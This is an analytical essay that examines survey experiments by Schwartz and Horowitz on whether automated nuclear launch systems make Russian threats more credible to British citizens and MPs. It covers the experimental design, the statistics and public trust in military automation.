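Even if two texts differ in only one detail, that detail could lead readers to assume other differences. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses experiments on whether voters are less willing to attack a democracy. Researchers describe a country to one group as "a democracy" and to the other as "not a democracy". But people who read that it is a democracy are also more likely to imagine it in Europe, and may be reluctant to bomb it for that reason. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it only makes the groups alike before they read the texts.

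Information equivalence is the requirement that two versions of a scenario differ, in the reader's mind, only in the feature being studied. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found some awareness that this requirement can fail in only 14 percent of them. They explain that it fails because readers are fairly sensible and, when they learn one fact, adjust their beliefs about whatever tends to go with it in the real world.

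Respondents who read that a leader has automated his nuclear arsenal might also infer that he is reckless, that he strongly wants Estonia, that he distrusts his own officers, or that his country has better technology than they had assumed. Some of these beliefs could raise their estimate of the chance of nuclear use even if the computer itself added no risk.

Some inferences of this sort are not flaws, because the requirement applies only to background facts, which are facts that automation would not change. A respondent who realises that nobody can plead with a computer has understood a real consequence of automation, and that inference belongs in the effect. Putin's character is a background fact because it predates the automated system.

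Respondents may infer from an automated system that Putin is reckless. This inference would not matter to a Russian planner who only wants to know whether announcing the system would frighten the British, because the planner would count it as part of the benefit. But Schwartz and Horowitz are testing the claim that a threat becomes more believable when a leader gives up control. The inference interferes with that test because a leader could look just as reckless without automating anything.

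Schwartz and Horowitz cite Dafoe and colleagues and use one of the remedies they discuss, stating the background facts outright, so respondents read about Putin, the end of the war in Ukraine and the military balance. Dafoe and colleagues tested this remedy and found that it works for the stated facts and others closely connected with them, but not for the rest. They also tried asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract, which did not work at all. Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario specifies who leads Russia and what weapons he has, but respondents have to infer how much risk he will accept and how good his programmers are.

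Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking for such leaks with placebo tests, in which researchers ask both groups about something the treatment should not affect. Schwartz and Horowitz could have asked how much risk Putin was willing to run before the crisis began. If the automated group gave a higher answer, the two texts would not be information equivalent. They report no such test in the main text of their article. Their question about how threatening Russia seems comes closest, but it is a poor placebo because computer control of its missiles might really make Russia more threatening.

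Dafoe and colleagues invented another remedy, which is to write an accident into the story so that luck determines which version of events occurs. Here, both groups could read that Putin had ordered the automated system, and one group could then read that a technical fault had delayed it, leaving the decision with him for now. Both groups would then have the same information about Putin's willingness to take risks. The design has its own drawbacks. For example, reading about the fault could lower respondents' confidence in Russian engineering. Still, it would come closer to isolating the effect of automation.

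### Who gets the final decision

The sentence about Putin's final decision spells out what "human-controlled" means, but its words "whether or not" also remind the reader that Putin can still choose not to launch. A leader trying to frighten NATO would not add that he was still undecided. Doing so is close to the mistake Schelling warned leaders against, of saying "may" when they should say "will".

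The effect of automation is the difference between two groups' average answers, so a gap can come from either group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent after a nuclear threat that did not mention who decides. The experiment would show a ten-point gap if mentioning the computer raised this estimate to 60 percent and the sentence about Putin left it at 50. It would show the same gap if mentioning the computer had no effect and the sentence about Putin lowered the estimate to 40. In the first case a leader gains by automating, but in the second he could get the same benefit by not mentioning that he is free to change his mind, which is less expensive and much less dangerous.

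Everyone read the ambiguous threat first, but it does not mention nuclear use, so it cannot serve as the plain nuclear threat in the example.

In Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about who would have the last word from both the human-controlled and automated texts. The main reason they gave was that a real automated system might well include some kind of override, so telling people that the computer would have the last word seemed too strong. They expected the change to make the two threats more similar and Study 2 a harder test, though they thought Study 1 had the advantage of a clearer contrast.

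The cut also changes the human-controlled threat. Its readers now learn that Putin has promised to launch immediately at the first sign of a NATO strike and has given the military this order. Nothing in the text requires him to make a further decision. Some readers will assume that he would have to confirm the order, while others may picture officers firing on the instructions they already have. For the second group, the comparison is between soldiers and a computer with the same standing order. That is a good test of whether machines seem more dependable than soldiers, but the theory calls for a test of a leader's freedom to back out, which this comparison does not quite provide.

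Everything else in the bundle stays the same. The automated group still reads about artificial intelligence, a second announcement, a trigger based on sensors and a system that is switched on. The response is still "completely automated", so readers can infer that Putin will not be deciding. The relative difference in length grows, to 64 words against 16.

If the gap changed between Study 1 and Study 2, the missing sentences may not be the reason, because the studies used different people five months apart, and respondents were not randomly assigned to the two wordings. A better design would vary each feature separately in a single study, so that some people read about a computer without AI and others about a human with a sensor. It would also need many more respondents.

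### What reading an earlier version can do

In the published article, Schwartz and Horowitz present Study 1 as a between-subjects experiment with two key conditions, and Study 2 as the same experiment with new wording. They mention the third condition, with its more implicit threat, in a footnote that refers readers to the appendix. Leaving it out of the main text is understandable, because the article is a short research note about automation, and the comparison of explicit with ambiguous threats is a separate topic. The dates and samples match those in the preprint, where they call the design a hybrid of within-subjects and between-subjects and model it on an earlier study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon. A reader of the article's main text alone would probably not realize that participants had answered the same questions about a milder threat just before reading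 the nuclear one.

This is a fairly minor worry for Studies 1 and 2, because everyone read the same ambiguous threat first. If that threat made people more anxious, it should have done so about equally in both groups, and the subtraction removes any shared effect. Liu and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* about designs with a common first version, which 14 of the 33 papers they reviewed used. The result then describes people who have already thought about a vaguer warning, which is arguably closer to how a real crisis would unfold.

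Answering the same question twice can still affect the results. People may want to look consistent and so stay near their first answer, which would shrink the gap between the groups. Or they may notice what has changed, guess what the researchers hope to find, and answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect, and it could widen the gap.

The evidence on demand effects is reassuring for ordinary online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset the researchers' hypothesis. This did not alter the treatment effects. People who don't adjust their answers to fit a hypothesis they have been told are unlikely to do so when they have to guess it. The evidence is less reassuring for the MPs, who read three versions of one scenario in a row and almost certainly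 noticed what was changing.

On consistency, Schwartz and Horowitz rely on *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021), which compared designs that ask once with designs that ask repeatedly. Both produced similar effects, and the repeated designs had standard errors 20 to 58 percent lower. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next, and it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A 20 percent reduction therefore has the same effect on precision as about 1.6 times as many respondents, and a 58 percent reduction the same effect as nearly six times as many. This is a strong argument for asking repeatedly in a study with 117 MPs and no prospect of finding several hundred more.

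Later work has qualified the claim that repetition is harmless. Jordan and colleagues ran six well-known experiments on three American samples, totaling 13,163 people, and randomly assigned respondents to answer once or repeatedly. The effect was smaller with repetition in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The typical reduction was about a fifth, so a true gap of ten points would appear as roughly eight. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated designs for most purposes, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. The British experiments therefore probably understate any gaps, which makes the gaps they found harder to dismiss. It is also a little more likely that a gap exists where they found almost none, as in the MPs' credibility estimates.

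### The order in which MPs read the threats

Study 3 has a further complication because the MPs read both nuclear threats, one after the other. An MP who has just read about a launch computer may find it a relief to have Putin in charge again, and give the human-controlled threat a lower number than she otherwise would. Researchers call such an after-effect carryover. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised the order to deal with it, which helps, but Liu and Zhang show that it is not always enough. When researchers combine the answers from both orders, what they get is:

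estimated effect = true effect + ½ × carryover gap

The carryover gap is the average after-effect of reading the human-controlled threat first, minus the average after-effect of reading the automated threat first. Half of this gap ends up in the estimate, so equal after-effects cancel out, however large they are.

Suppose that automation really adds 4 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use. Suppose also that reading the automated threat first lowers an MP's later answer about the human-controlled threat by 3 points, while reading the human-controlled threat first has no effect on the later answer. The carryover gap is then 0 − (−3) = 3. Comparing answers to the first threat each MP reads gives the correct difference of 4 points, comparing answers to the second gives 7, and the average of the two is 5.5. If dread of the computer instead carried over and raised the later answer by 3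 points, the average would be 2.5.

Using only the first nuclear threat each MP read would avoid the problem, but it would again leave two groups of fewer than 60. Testing for a carryover gap doesn't help much either. Liu and Zhang show that, under ordinary conditions, such a test is less likely to detect a carryover gap than a simple comparison of first answers is to detect the treatment effect. They suggest asking how large the gap would have to be to overturn the result.

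Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.02 for the MPs' greater reluctance to defy the automated threat. Assuming a two-sided test, Liu and Zhang's formula implies that a carryover gap in the same direction as the estimated effect and about a third as large would make that result statistically insignificant. Liu and Zhang calculated the gaps in eight papers with significant results. In five, the average gap was in the opposite direction, so the design had understated the effect. In the other three, it was between 4 and 24 percent of the estimate. If the MPs behaved like the respondents in those papers, their result would remain significant, but by a small margin.

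## How British citizens judged the two threats

British citizens thought a Russian nuclear strike was clearly more likely if a computer controlled the launch than if Putin did. Computer control had much less effect on whether they wanted Britain to defy the threat, and no significant effect on their wider views of Russia and British defence.

### Belief that Russia would launch

In Study 1, people who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use after a NATO strike 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read the human-controlled threat. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the difference was statistically significant (p < .001).

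How closely this figure pins down the true effect depends on how much people's answers vary. The standard error of the difference between two equally large groups is:

standard error = √(s²/n + s²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average, and n is the number of people in each group. Study 1 had about 400 people per group. If s was 30 points, a plausible guess for answers between 0 and 100, the standard error was √(900/400 + 900/400), or about 2.1 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 8 to 16.5 points.

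A different guess about s would change the width of that range, but the effect of automation would remain statistically significant. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is about 50, which would occur if half the respondents answered 0 and half answered 100. Even then, the standard error would be only 3.5 points and the p-value below .001.

The two groups' answers overlapped a great deal, however. If the answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, a random person who had read about the computer would give a higher number than a random person from the other group only about 61 percent of the time. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz call their effects "meaningful but modest", which seems right.

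The credibility result held in Study 2. Schwartz and Horowitz say that almost all their core results did, and the only exception they name is effectiveness. The main text of their article gives no figure for credibility in Study 2, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* probably does. It reports that automation made the public "over 13 percentage points" more likely to expect a launch, based on a sample of "over 1,000 British citizens". That matches Study 2, which had about 1,060 participants. Study 1 had only 800, and "over 1,000" would be a strange way to describe the 1,860 in both studies together.

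They do not say which study they mean, though, and a mix-up is possible because perceived accident risk in Study 1 also rose by just over 13 points. The figure is probably the Study 2 estimate. Even if it is, the two estimates do not show that the effect grew between the studies. They differ by less than one point, which is well within sampling error, since the same assumed standard deviation gives the difference a standard error of about 2.8 points.

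The effect persisted in Study 2, which removed the two sentences about who makes the final decision. The reminder that Putin could still choose not to launch therefore cannot fully explain the gap in Study 1. But Study 2 kept the other differences between the texts, such as the mention of AI and the broader trigger, and these could have produced the gap again.

### Willingness to defy the threat

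Study 1 also supported the prediction that automated threats would make people more willing to back down, though less strongly. People who read the automated threat were more opposed to crossing Putin's red line on the seven-point scale (p < .05). The most striking difference Schwartz and Horowitz report is that 20 percent were "strongly opposed" after the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent after the human-controlled one. Each group had about 400 people, so this was roughly 80 people compared with 44.

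Support for crossing the line changed less. It was 42 percent after one threat and 47 percent after the other, and the lower figure presumably belongs to the automated threat, which produced more opposition. A five-point gap between groups of this size has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so by itself it could easily be due to chance.

Strong opposition rose by about nine points, while support fell by about five. The other four points or so must have come from people who were neutral or less firmly opposed. So automation seems to have strengthened existing doubts about as much as it turned supporters away. In a crisis, a prime minister would find the country only slightly less willing to fight, but would face nearly twice as many people who strongly objected, which would matter if mass protests were a concern. The average over the whole scale is still the fairest summary, since anyone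 who looks at seven possible answers separately will find some gaps that are larger than others.

A fairly large change in belief produced only a small change in support because people switch sides only if the danger passes the most they are willing to accept. For example, three people might all put the chance of nuclear use at 48 percent under the human-controlled threat and 60 percent under the automated one. If the first would accept a 20 percent risk for Estonia, the second 55 percent and the third 90 percent, only the second would change sides. The first would oppose the strike under either threat, and the third would support it under either. Perceived accident risk also rose by about as much as credibility did, which by the second formula should have cancelled most of the extra leverage.

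Many people who supported a NATO strike may not have thought it would probably lead to nuclear war. Across both nuclear threats in Study 1, 56 percent of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO struck, and 45 percent supported striking. Because these shares add up to 101 percent, the two groups could be almost entirely different people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that support stayed high partly because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and partly because some respondents thought Russia was bluffing.

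In Study 2, the effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz say it was "estimated less precisely" there, which is slightly odd because Study 2 had about a third more people. If their answers were as spread out as those in Study 1, the standard error should have been about 13 percent smaller, so the estimated effect must also have shrunk to lose significance. Schwartz and Horowitz did expect a smaller effect from the softer wording.

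It would be a mistake to call this a failed replication. One result can be significant and another not even though the two are compatible. The following numbers are invented, but they fit the published description:

| | Extra opposition, in scale points | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Study 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Gap between the studies | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
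| Both studies combined | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The estimated effect here is less than half as large in Study 2 as in Study 1, and it is far from significant. The difference between the two studies could easily be due to chance, though, and the combined estimate is still significant. If the true effect were 0.19, a study the size of Study 2 would fail to detect it more than half the time. Study 2 would be a real failure to replicate if its estimate were near zero and its standard error were small enough to rule out the effect from Study 1.

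But Study 2 does not confirm the effect either. Its estimate is in the predicted direction, which is weak support because there would be a 50% chance of that even if automation made no difference. The first study to find a small effect also tends to exaggerate it, because overestimates are more likely than underestimates to reach statistical significance. Automation probably makes the British public a little less willing to defy Russia, but the true effect is probably smaller than Study 1 suggests. There is much stronger evidence that automation makes the threat more believable.

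### How much of the effect runs through belief

The theory holds that automation makes people back down because it makes them expect a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate step from the rest. In Study 1, they estimate that belief in the threat accounts for over 25 percent of automation's effect on willingness to back down.

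A simple version of the calculation goes like this, with invented numbers except for the 12.3:

1. Compare the two groups to find automation's total effect on opposition to the strike. Say it is 0.30 points on the seven-point scale.
2. Compare the groups again to find its effect on belief, which was 12.3 percentage points.
3. Among people who read the same threat, work out how opposition rises with belief. Say that people who put the chance of nuclear use 10 points higher are 0.065 points more opposed.
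4. Multiply the second result by the third. A rise of 12.3 points in belief corresponds to 0.08 points more opposition.
5. Divide by the total effect. Belief accounts for 0.08 out of 0.30, or about 27 percent.

Random assignment protects the first two steps but not the third, because respondents' beliefs about the chance of a launch were not randomly assigned. Those who thought a launch likely may have differed from those who thought it unlikely in many other ways, some of which could also affect their views on the strike. An anxious person might give a high chance of nuclear war and also oppose every military operation, without the first causing the second. Views on the strike could also influence the stated beliefs, if someone who dislikes the idea of fighting for Estonia exaggerates the danger to justify staying out.

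If people who expect a deliberate launch also expect an accidental one, the analysis may attribute some of the effect of fearing accidents to belief in the threat. Like the earlier problems, this would probably make the share attributed to belief too large. Careless answers could make it too small, because a percentage chance made up on the spot is a poor measure of what a respondent thinks, and so a poor predictor of anything else.

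Even if the estimate is right, it poses a problem for the theory, because the argument about tied hands depends on belief, and belief explains only a little over a quarter of the effect. Something else explains most of the rest, perhaps fear of a malfunction, disgust at the idea of a machine killing people, or a feeling that no one could negotiate with it. Any of these might still help a leader who wants to frighten Britain.

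Researchers could test the link more directly by changing people's beliefs at random. For example, everyone could read the same nuclear threat and then be randomly told that British intelligence puts the chance of a launch at either 30 or 60 percent. If those told 60 percent were much more willing to back down, belief itself would matter. Some people would no doubt ignore the intelligence report, and others might conclude from the higher figure that Putin was more reckless, but this design would still be better than comparing people who happened to believe different things.

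### The effect of mentioning nuclear weapons at all

Russia could also frighten people without automation, by openly threatening nuclear use instead of giving a vague warning. Schwartz and Horowitz found strong evidence that the ambiguous threat was less credible and less effective than the two nuclear threats. In Study 1, 35 percent of respondents put the chance of nuclear use above 50 percent after reading the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 percent after reading one of the nuclear threats. Support for striking Russian forces was 54 percent after the ambiguous threat and 45 percent after a nuclear one, and people who read a nuclear threat were also less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not ruled out.

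The 21-point rise in belief and the 12.3 points for automation measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that plain speaking works much better. The first is a change in the share of people who think nuclear use is more likely than not, and the second is a change in the average percentage chance. The first also combines people who read about Putin with people who read about the computer.

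A rough conversion makes the two comparable. It assumes that answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, and that the combined figure of 56 percent reflects the 12.3-point gap between the two nuclear threats. The shares for those threats in the bottom row are estimates from this conversion.

| | Ambiguous | Human-controlled | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support crossing the red line | 54% | 47% | 42% |
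| Think nuclear use more likely than not | 35% | about 48% | about 64% |

An open nuclear threat from Putin raises the share expecting nuclear use by about 13 points, and handing the decision to the computer adds about 16 more. Support falls by seven points with the open threat and by another five with the computer. A Russian leader could therefore get roughly half of the total effect by openly threatening nuclear use, without the danger of automating the decision.

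The evidence for the first step is weaker than that for the second. Everyone read the ambiguous threat first, so the change in their answers could partly reflect being asked twice, or seeing the story obviously get worse. The texts also differ in more than whether they mention nuclear weapons. The ambiguous warning names no punishment or target, while in the nuclear threats Russia would hit Britain, and British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. British respondents may well have reacted to their own country being a target.

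Ordinary opinion polling gives some idea of whether these respondents were unusually easy to frighten. In YouGov's *Fears are high, but far fewer see such attacks as likely*, 33 percent of Britons thought Russia was likely to launch a nuclear attack against the West, 42 percent thought it unlikely, and 25 percent did not know. Only 10 percent said "very likely" and 12 percent "very unlikely". The 33 percent is close to the 35 percent who expected nuclear use after the ambiguous threat.

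The match is inexact because the poll did not ask people to imagine that NATO had just bombed Russian troops, a scenario that ought to make nuclear use seem more likely. However, the poll allowed people to say they did not know, and 44 percent of those who gave an opinion expected an attack. So nothing suggests that the people in the experiment were unusually worried to begin with.

Britons were also divided when YouGov (2024) asked 6,818 adults whether Putin's nuclear threats over Western support for Ukraine were more of a genuine threat or more of a bluff. No answer drew more than 43 percent of respondents. The 12-point shift in credibility could hardly have occurred if the public had already been certain that Putin would launch or that he would not.

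Many people are undecided, but respondents in the experiments had to give a percentage. Those with no real opinion might have picked 50 or reacted to whatever detail in the text sounded most alarming, such as an AI system that is already switched on. Some of the 12.3 points may therefore come from people with very weak views, who might change them again after a little news coverage.

### The backlash that did not appear

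In Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz did not find the backlash predicted in H3, H4 and H5. There was no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats in how threatening Russia seemed to respondents, or in their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that floor and ceiling effects help to explain this. When nearly everyone already gives the lowest or highest possible answer, the average can hardly go any lower or higher. They say any nuclear threat led people to see Russia as very threatening and to give little support to disarmament, so the kind of threat could make little difference to their answers.

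This is quite plausible for threat perception. *Security threats and military spending* (2025), from the National Centre for Social Research, reports that 90 percent of people in Britain regard Russia as a serious threat to global peace, compared with 78 percent for Iran, the next highest. Those respondents had not just read a scenario in which Russia invaded a NATO country and threatened to bomb Britain, so people who had would have little room to report greater alarm.

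The explanation is less convincing for military spending, which Schwartz and Horowitz do not use as one of their examples. NatCen found that only 9 percent of people would make defence the top priority for extra government spending, ahead of areas such as health and education. This is a stricter test than asking whether Britain should spend more on its military, since people can support more defence spending and still put health first. Still, the result suggests that public support for military spending has room to grow.

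The polling on disarmament is only indirect. In YouGov's *The nuclear dilemma*, 55 percent of Britons would support a nuclear counterattack if another country attacked Britain with nuclear weapons, 22 percent would oppose it, and 23 percent did not know. Among people aged 16 to 24, 34 percent would oppose it. Some people who oppose a counterattack may still want to keep the weapons as a deterrent. But with this much opposition to using them even after a nuclear attack, a fair number of Britons would probably consider giving them up. A Russian invasion could shrink that group without making it disappear.

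Study 1 also provides some evidence that responses had not reached the ends of the scales. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the nuclear threats made Russia seem more threatening, increased the share of respondents who wanted to raise defence spending "significantly", and reduced support for disarmament. All three measures therefore had room to move when respondents read the first scenario. The nuclear threats may have used up the remaining room, but it is not obvious that they did.

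A simpler possibility is that the effects exist but are small. With 400 people in each group, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of one-fifth of a standard deviation. The effect on credibility was about twice that size, if the standard deviation was 30. A study with groups of 400 would usually miss an effect of one-tenth of a standard deviation.

Or people may have seen no reason for the launch computer to change their views on defence. Someone who thinks Russia is dangerous because it invades its neighbours already has enough reason to support a strong defence. More military spending would not do much about a computer that fires when NATO attacks. If the threat of retaliation does not affect whether a machine launches, as the theory says, then Britain's nuclear weapons cannot deter the machine, although they might deter Putin from switching it on. Respondents who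 followed this reasoning might have valued the British arsenal less after reading about the automated threat, which would offset the reaction of those who felt less safe.

Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from these null results that automation has somewhat smaller downsides for the threatening state than they had expected. Their explanation does not clearly support this conclusion. If respondents were already as alarmed as they could be, automation had little to add. But if they had only reached the top of the survey's scale, the survey could not measure any further alarm, and the downsides might still be large. Someone who chose the highest answer when Putin made the threat might be far more frightened by the computer but could only give the same answer.

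The conclusion also depends on what the leader would otherwise have done. Leaders often avoid explicit nuclear threats, so the realistic alternative to an automated threat may be a vague warning. Compared with such a warning, an automated threat would have all the drawbacks of an open nuclear threat, including a British public that wants to rearm.

### Hawks, doves and people who know about AI

Schwartz and Horowitz found no consistent differences in the average effect of 12.3 points by hawkishness, support for NATO, support for military aid to Ukraine, or how much respondents said they knew about international relations or AI. If the effect had come entirely from people who know little about AI, it would tell us little about how informed people would react. The main results also held after adjusting for factors such as political identification, education and gender.

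This is consistent with YouGov's polling, which tended to show no differences across political or social groups in how likely people thought a Russian nuclear attack was.

But Study 1 was too small to detect anything except very large differences. Suppose half the respondents were hawks and half were doves. The effect of automation within each half would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 4.2, twice that of the main result. The difference would have to be about 12 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, for instance an effect of 18 points among doves and 6 among hawks. The study would most likely miss a difference of 5 points, though one that size would still be interesting.

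The measure of AI knowledge is limited because respondents rated themselves. Some who claimed to know a lot may have used a chatbot only a few times, while an engineer who knows how often these systems fail might give a modest answer. The result makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from people who admit to knowing nothing about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how experts would judge the threat.

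## Perceived risk of accidental launch and trust in military machines

British citizens also thought the computer was more likely to launch by mistake. In Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by accident even if NATO respected the red line. People who read the automated threat put the chance over 13 percentage points higher than people who read the human-controlled one. As with credibility, the gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the preprint of the study, the main results held when respondents who failed an attention check were excluded.

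Study 2 seems to have found the same thing, although the article's main text gives no figure for it. Schwartz and Horowitz do not list accident risk as an exception. They also describe the Members of Parliament, who saw little difference in accident risk between the two threats, as diverging from both groups of citizens, which suggests that the citizens in Study 2 did see a difference.

Some of the 13-point gap may come from the computer's broader trigger, since a respondent could reasonably call it a mistake if the computer fired in response to something Putin had not forbidden. Nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to distrust of computers rather than to an overly broad rule.

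Fear of an accidental launch by an automated system is reasonable. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* describes how its operators fed it mostly data that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression, and how its biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983. Speed is another problem. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city hit by an accidental nuclear strike would not. People also make terrible mistakes, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether an automated launch system would be more accident-prone than a human leader.

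### Does fear of accidents help the state that makes the threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the perceived risk of accidental launch might make a nuclear threat more effective, because the target may back down to avoid an accident, either after weighing the odds or simply because it dislikes risk.

The leverage formula is less encouraging for Russia. Leverage depends on D − C, the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line minus the chance if it holds back. Schwartz and Horowitz do not calculate this difference, but the change in it can be estimated from their results. Automation raised D by 12.3 points and, if the accident question is taken as a measure of C, raised C by a little over 13. D − C therefore fell by about one point, which is effectively no change.

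The table shows this with invented starting levels of 48 and 25 percent. Other starting levels would change the D and C columns but not the one-point fall in the last column.

| Threat | D | C | D − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled | 48% | 25% | 23 points |
| Automated | 60% | 38% | 22 points |

Everyone in the bottom row is in more danger, but a British government that gives in gets no more protection than it would have got from Putin.

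If answers to each question had a standard deviation of 30 points, and each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in D − C would run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3. So Russia might have gained a little leverage, but far less than the 12 points that the credibility result alone suggests.

The accident result also casts some doubt on what the credibility result means. An accidental launch after a NATO strike would count as nuclear use in the credibility question. Suppose that an accident is as likely after a strike as before one, and call T the chance that Russia carries out its threat if no accident happens. Then:

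D = C + (1 − C)·T

With the starting levels in the table, T is 0.31. If automation raises C from 25 to 38 percent but leaves T unchanged, meaning that nobody thinks the computer is more determined than Putin, D becomes 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.31, or 57 percent. Fear of accidents would then account for nine of the 12 points, leaving about three for the tied-hands theory. If C had started at 10 percent, fear of accidents would still account for seven or eight points.

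Schwartz and Horowitz treat the rise in credibility as evidence that a leader can bind himself by delegating to a machine, but a belief that Russian software is dangerous could have produced much of the rise. Many respondents, though, probably pictured a deliberate Russian reply when they answered the credibility question and thought about malfunctions only when a later question raised them.

### What the subtraction might miss

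If Russia switched its system off once NATO backed down, Britain would face the extra accident risk only during the crisis. If people expected the shutdown to remove half of the added risk, C would rise by about 6.5 points instead of 13, and automation would increase Russia's leverage by about 6 points.

In this scenario, though, Russia has little reason to switch the system off. If NATO backs down, the Russian army stays in Estonia, and the computer is there to protect that army from NATO missiles and aircraft. The system would presumably stay on for as long as Moscow feared a strike, which could be years. Even a small risk adds up over that time. An accident risk of 2 percent a month comes to about 21 percent over one year and 52 percent over three. The accident question, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, sets no time limit, so some respondents may have been thinking about the next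 week and others about many years.

A frightened target could also tamper with its opponent's nuclear system instead of giving in. *Out of the Loop Again* cites war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some players a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system, and many of those players used it in a tense crisis. A government that thought a Russian computer might launch a nuclear strike at any moment would have an even stronger motive to tamper with it, and doing so could easily cause an accidental launch.

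Ordinary people may not calculate D − C at all. Someone who has just read about a computer with nuclear weapons may want Britain to stay away from it without asking how much safer that would make anyone. Study 1 gives this idea some support, because opposition to the strike rose slightly under automation even though D − C did not, and belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of that rise. Study 2 found no significant rise in opposition, which is closer to what the formula predicts. A government with analysts would presumably calculate D − C, or something similar, but a Prolific respondent probably would not.

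The two explanations lead to opposite predictions, which researchers could test by comparing respondents who read the same threat and gave the same answer on credibility but different answers on accidents. If fear of accidents helps Russia, the people most worried about accidents should be the most opposed to a NATO strike. If the formula is right, they should be the least opposed, because they see less to gain by holding back. Schwartz and Horowitz have posted their replication files, and the citizens answered both questions, so anyone could run this test. It would not be conclusive, since a generally anxious person might give high answers to everything and also dislike wars.

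It may also be wrong to subtract one answer from the other, because the accident question leaves out the possibility that Russia attacks deliberately even if NATO does not strike. This omission matters only if automation changes how likely people think such an attack is. It would be better to ask for the chance of any Russian nuclear use in the next month if NATO strikes, and the chance if it does not.

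### Trusting machines too much and too little

Automation bias, introduced earlier as deference to automated systems, means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alarm went off. Algorithm aversion means preferring one's own or another person's judgment to a machine's output, despite evidence that the machine does better.

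Militaries have killed people by mistake both when relying on automated systems and when overruling them. In 2003, American-made Patriot air defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people after the automated system misidentified friendly aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames a practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

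Aversion to machines seems to have at least two sources. The first is that people forgive machines less than humans. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* quotes Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 explanation that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The second is a moral objection. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found in nine studies that people did not want machines making driving, legal, medical or military decisions with moral consequences, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Fewer errors would help with the first problem but not obviously with the second.

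Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that people would distrust automated launch systems, although they knew that automation bias suggested the opposite. They cited the crashes, chatbot errors and films mentioned earlier, as well as a survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, 29 of them on security, and describes a general pattern in which people support AI that assists human judgment and are more sceptical of AI that replaces it. This pattern also favours the prediction of distrust, because a launch computer is an extreme case of AI replacing human judgment.

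### Advice that people can overrule

Most experiments on trust in military AI concern systems that advise a person. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers also randomised whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had gone through "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

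Respondents with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to rely on its advice. They had a 25 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving it, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, these percentages measure how often people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much, since changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is good.

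Respondents' general opinions of AI were just as mixed. About 46 percent agreed that AI was on balance more accurate than humans, and 43 percent called it dangerous. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a computer is usually right and still not want it to control nuclear weapons.

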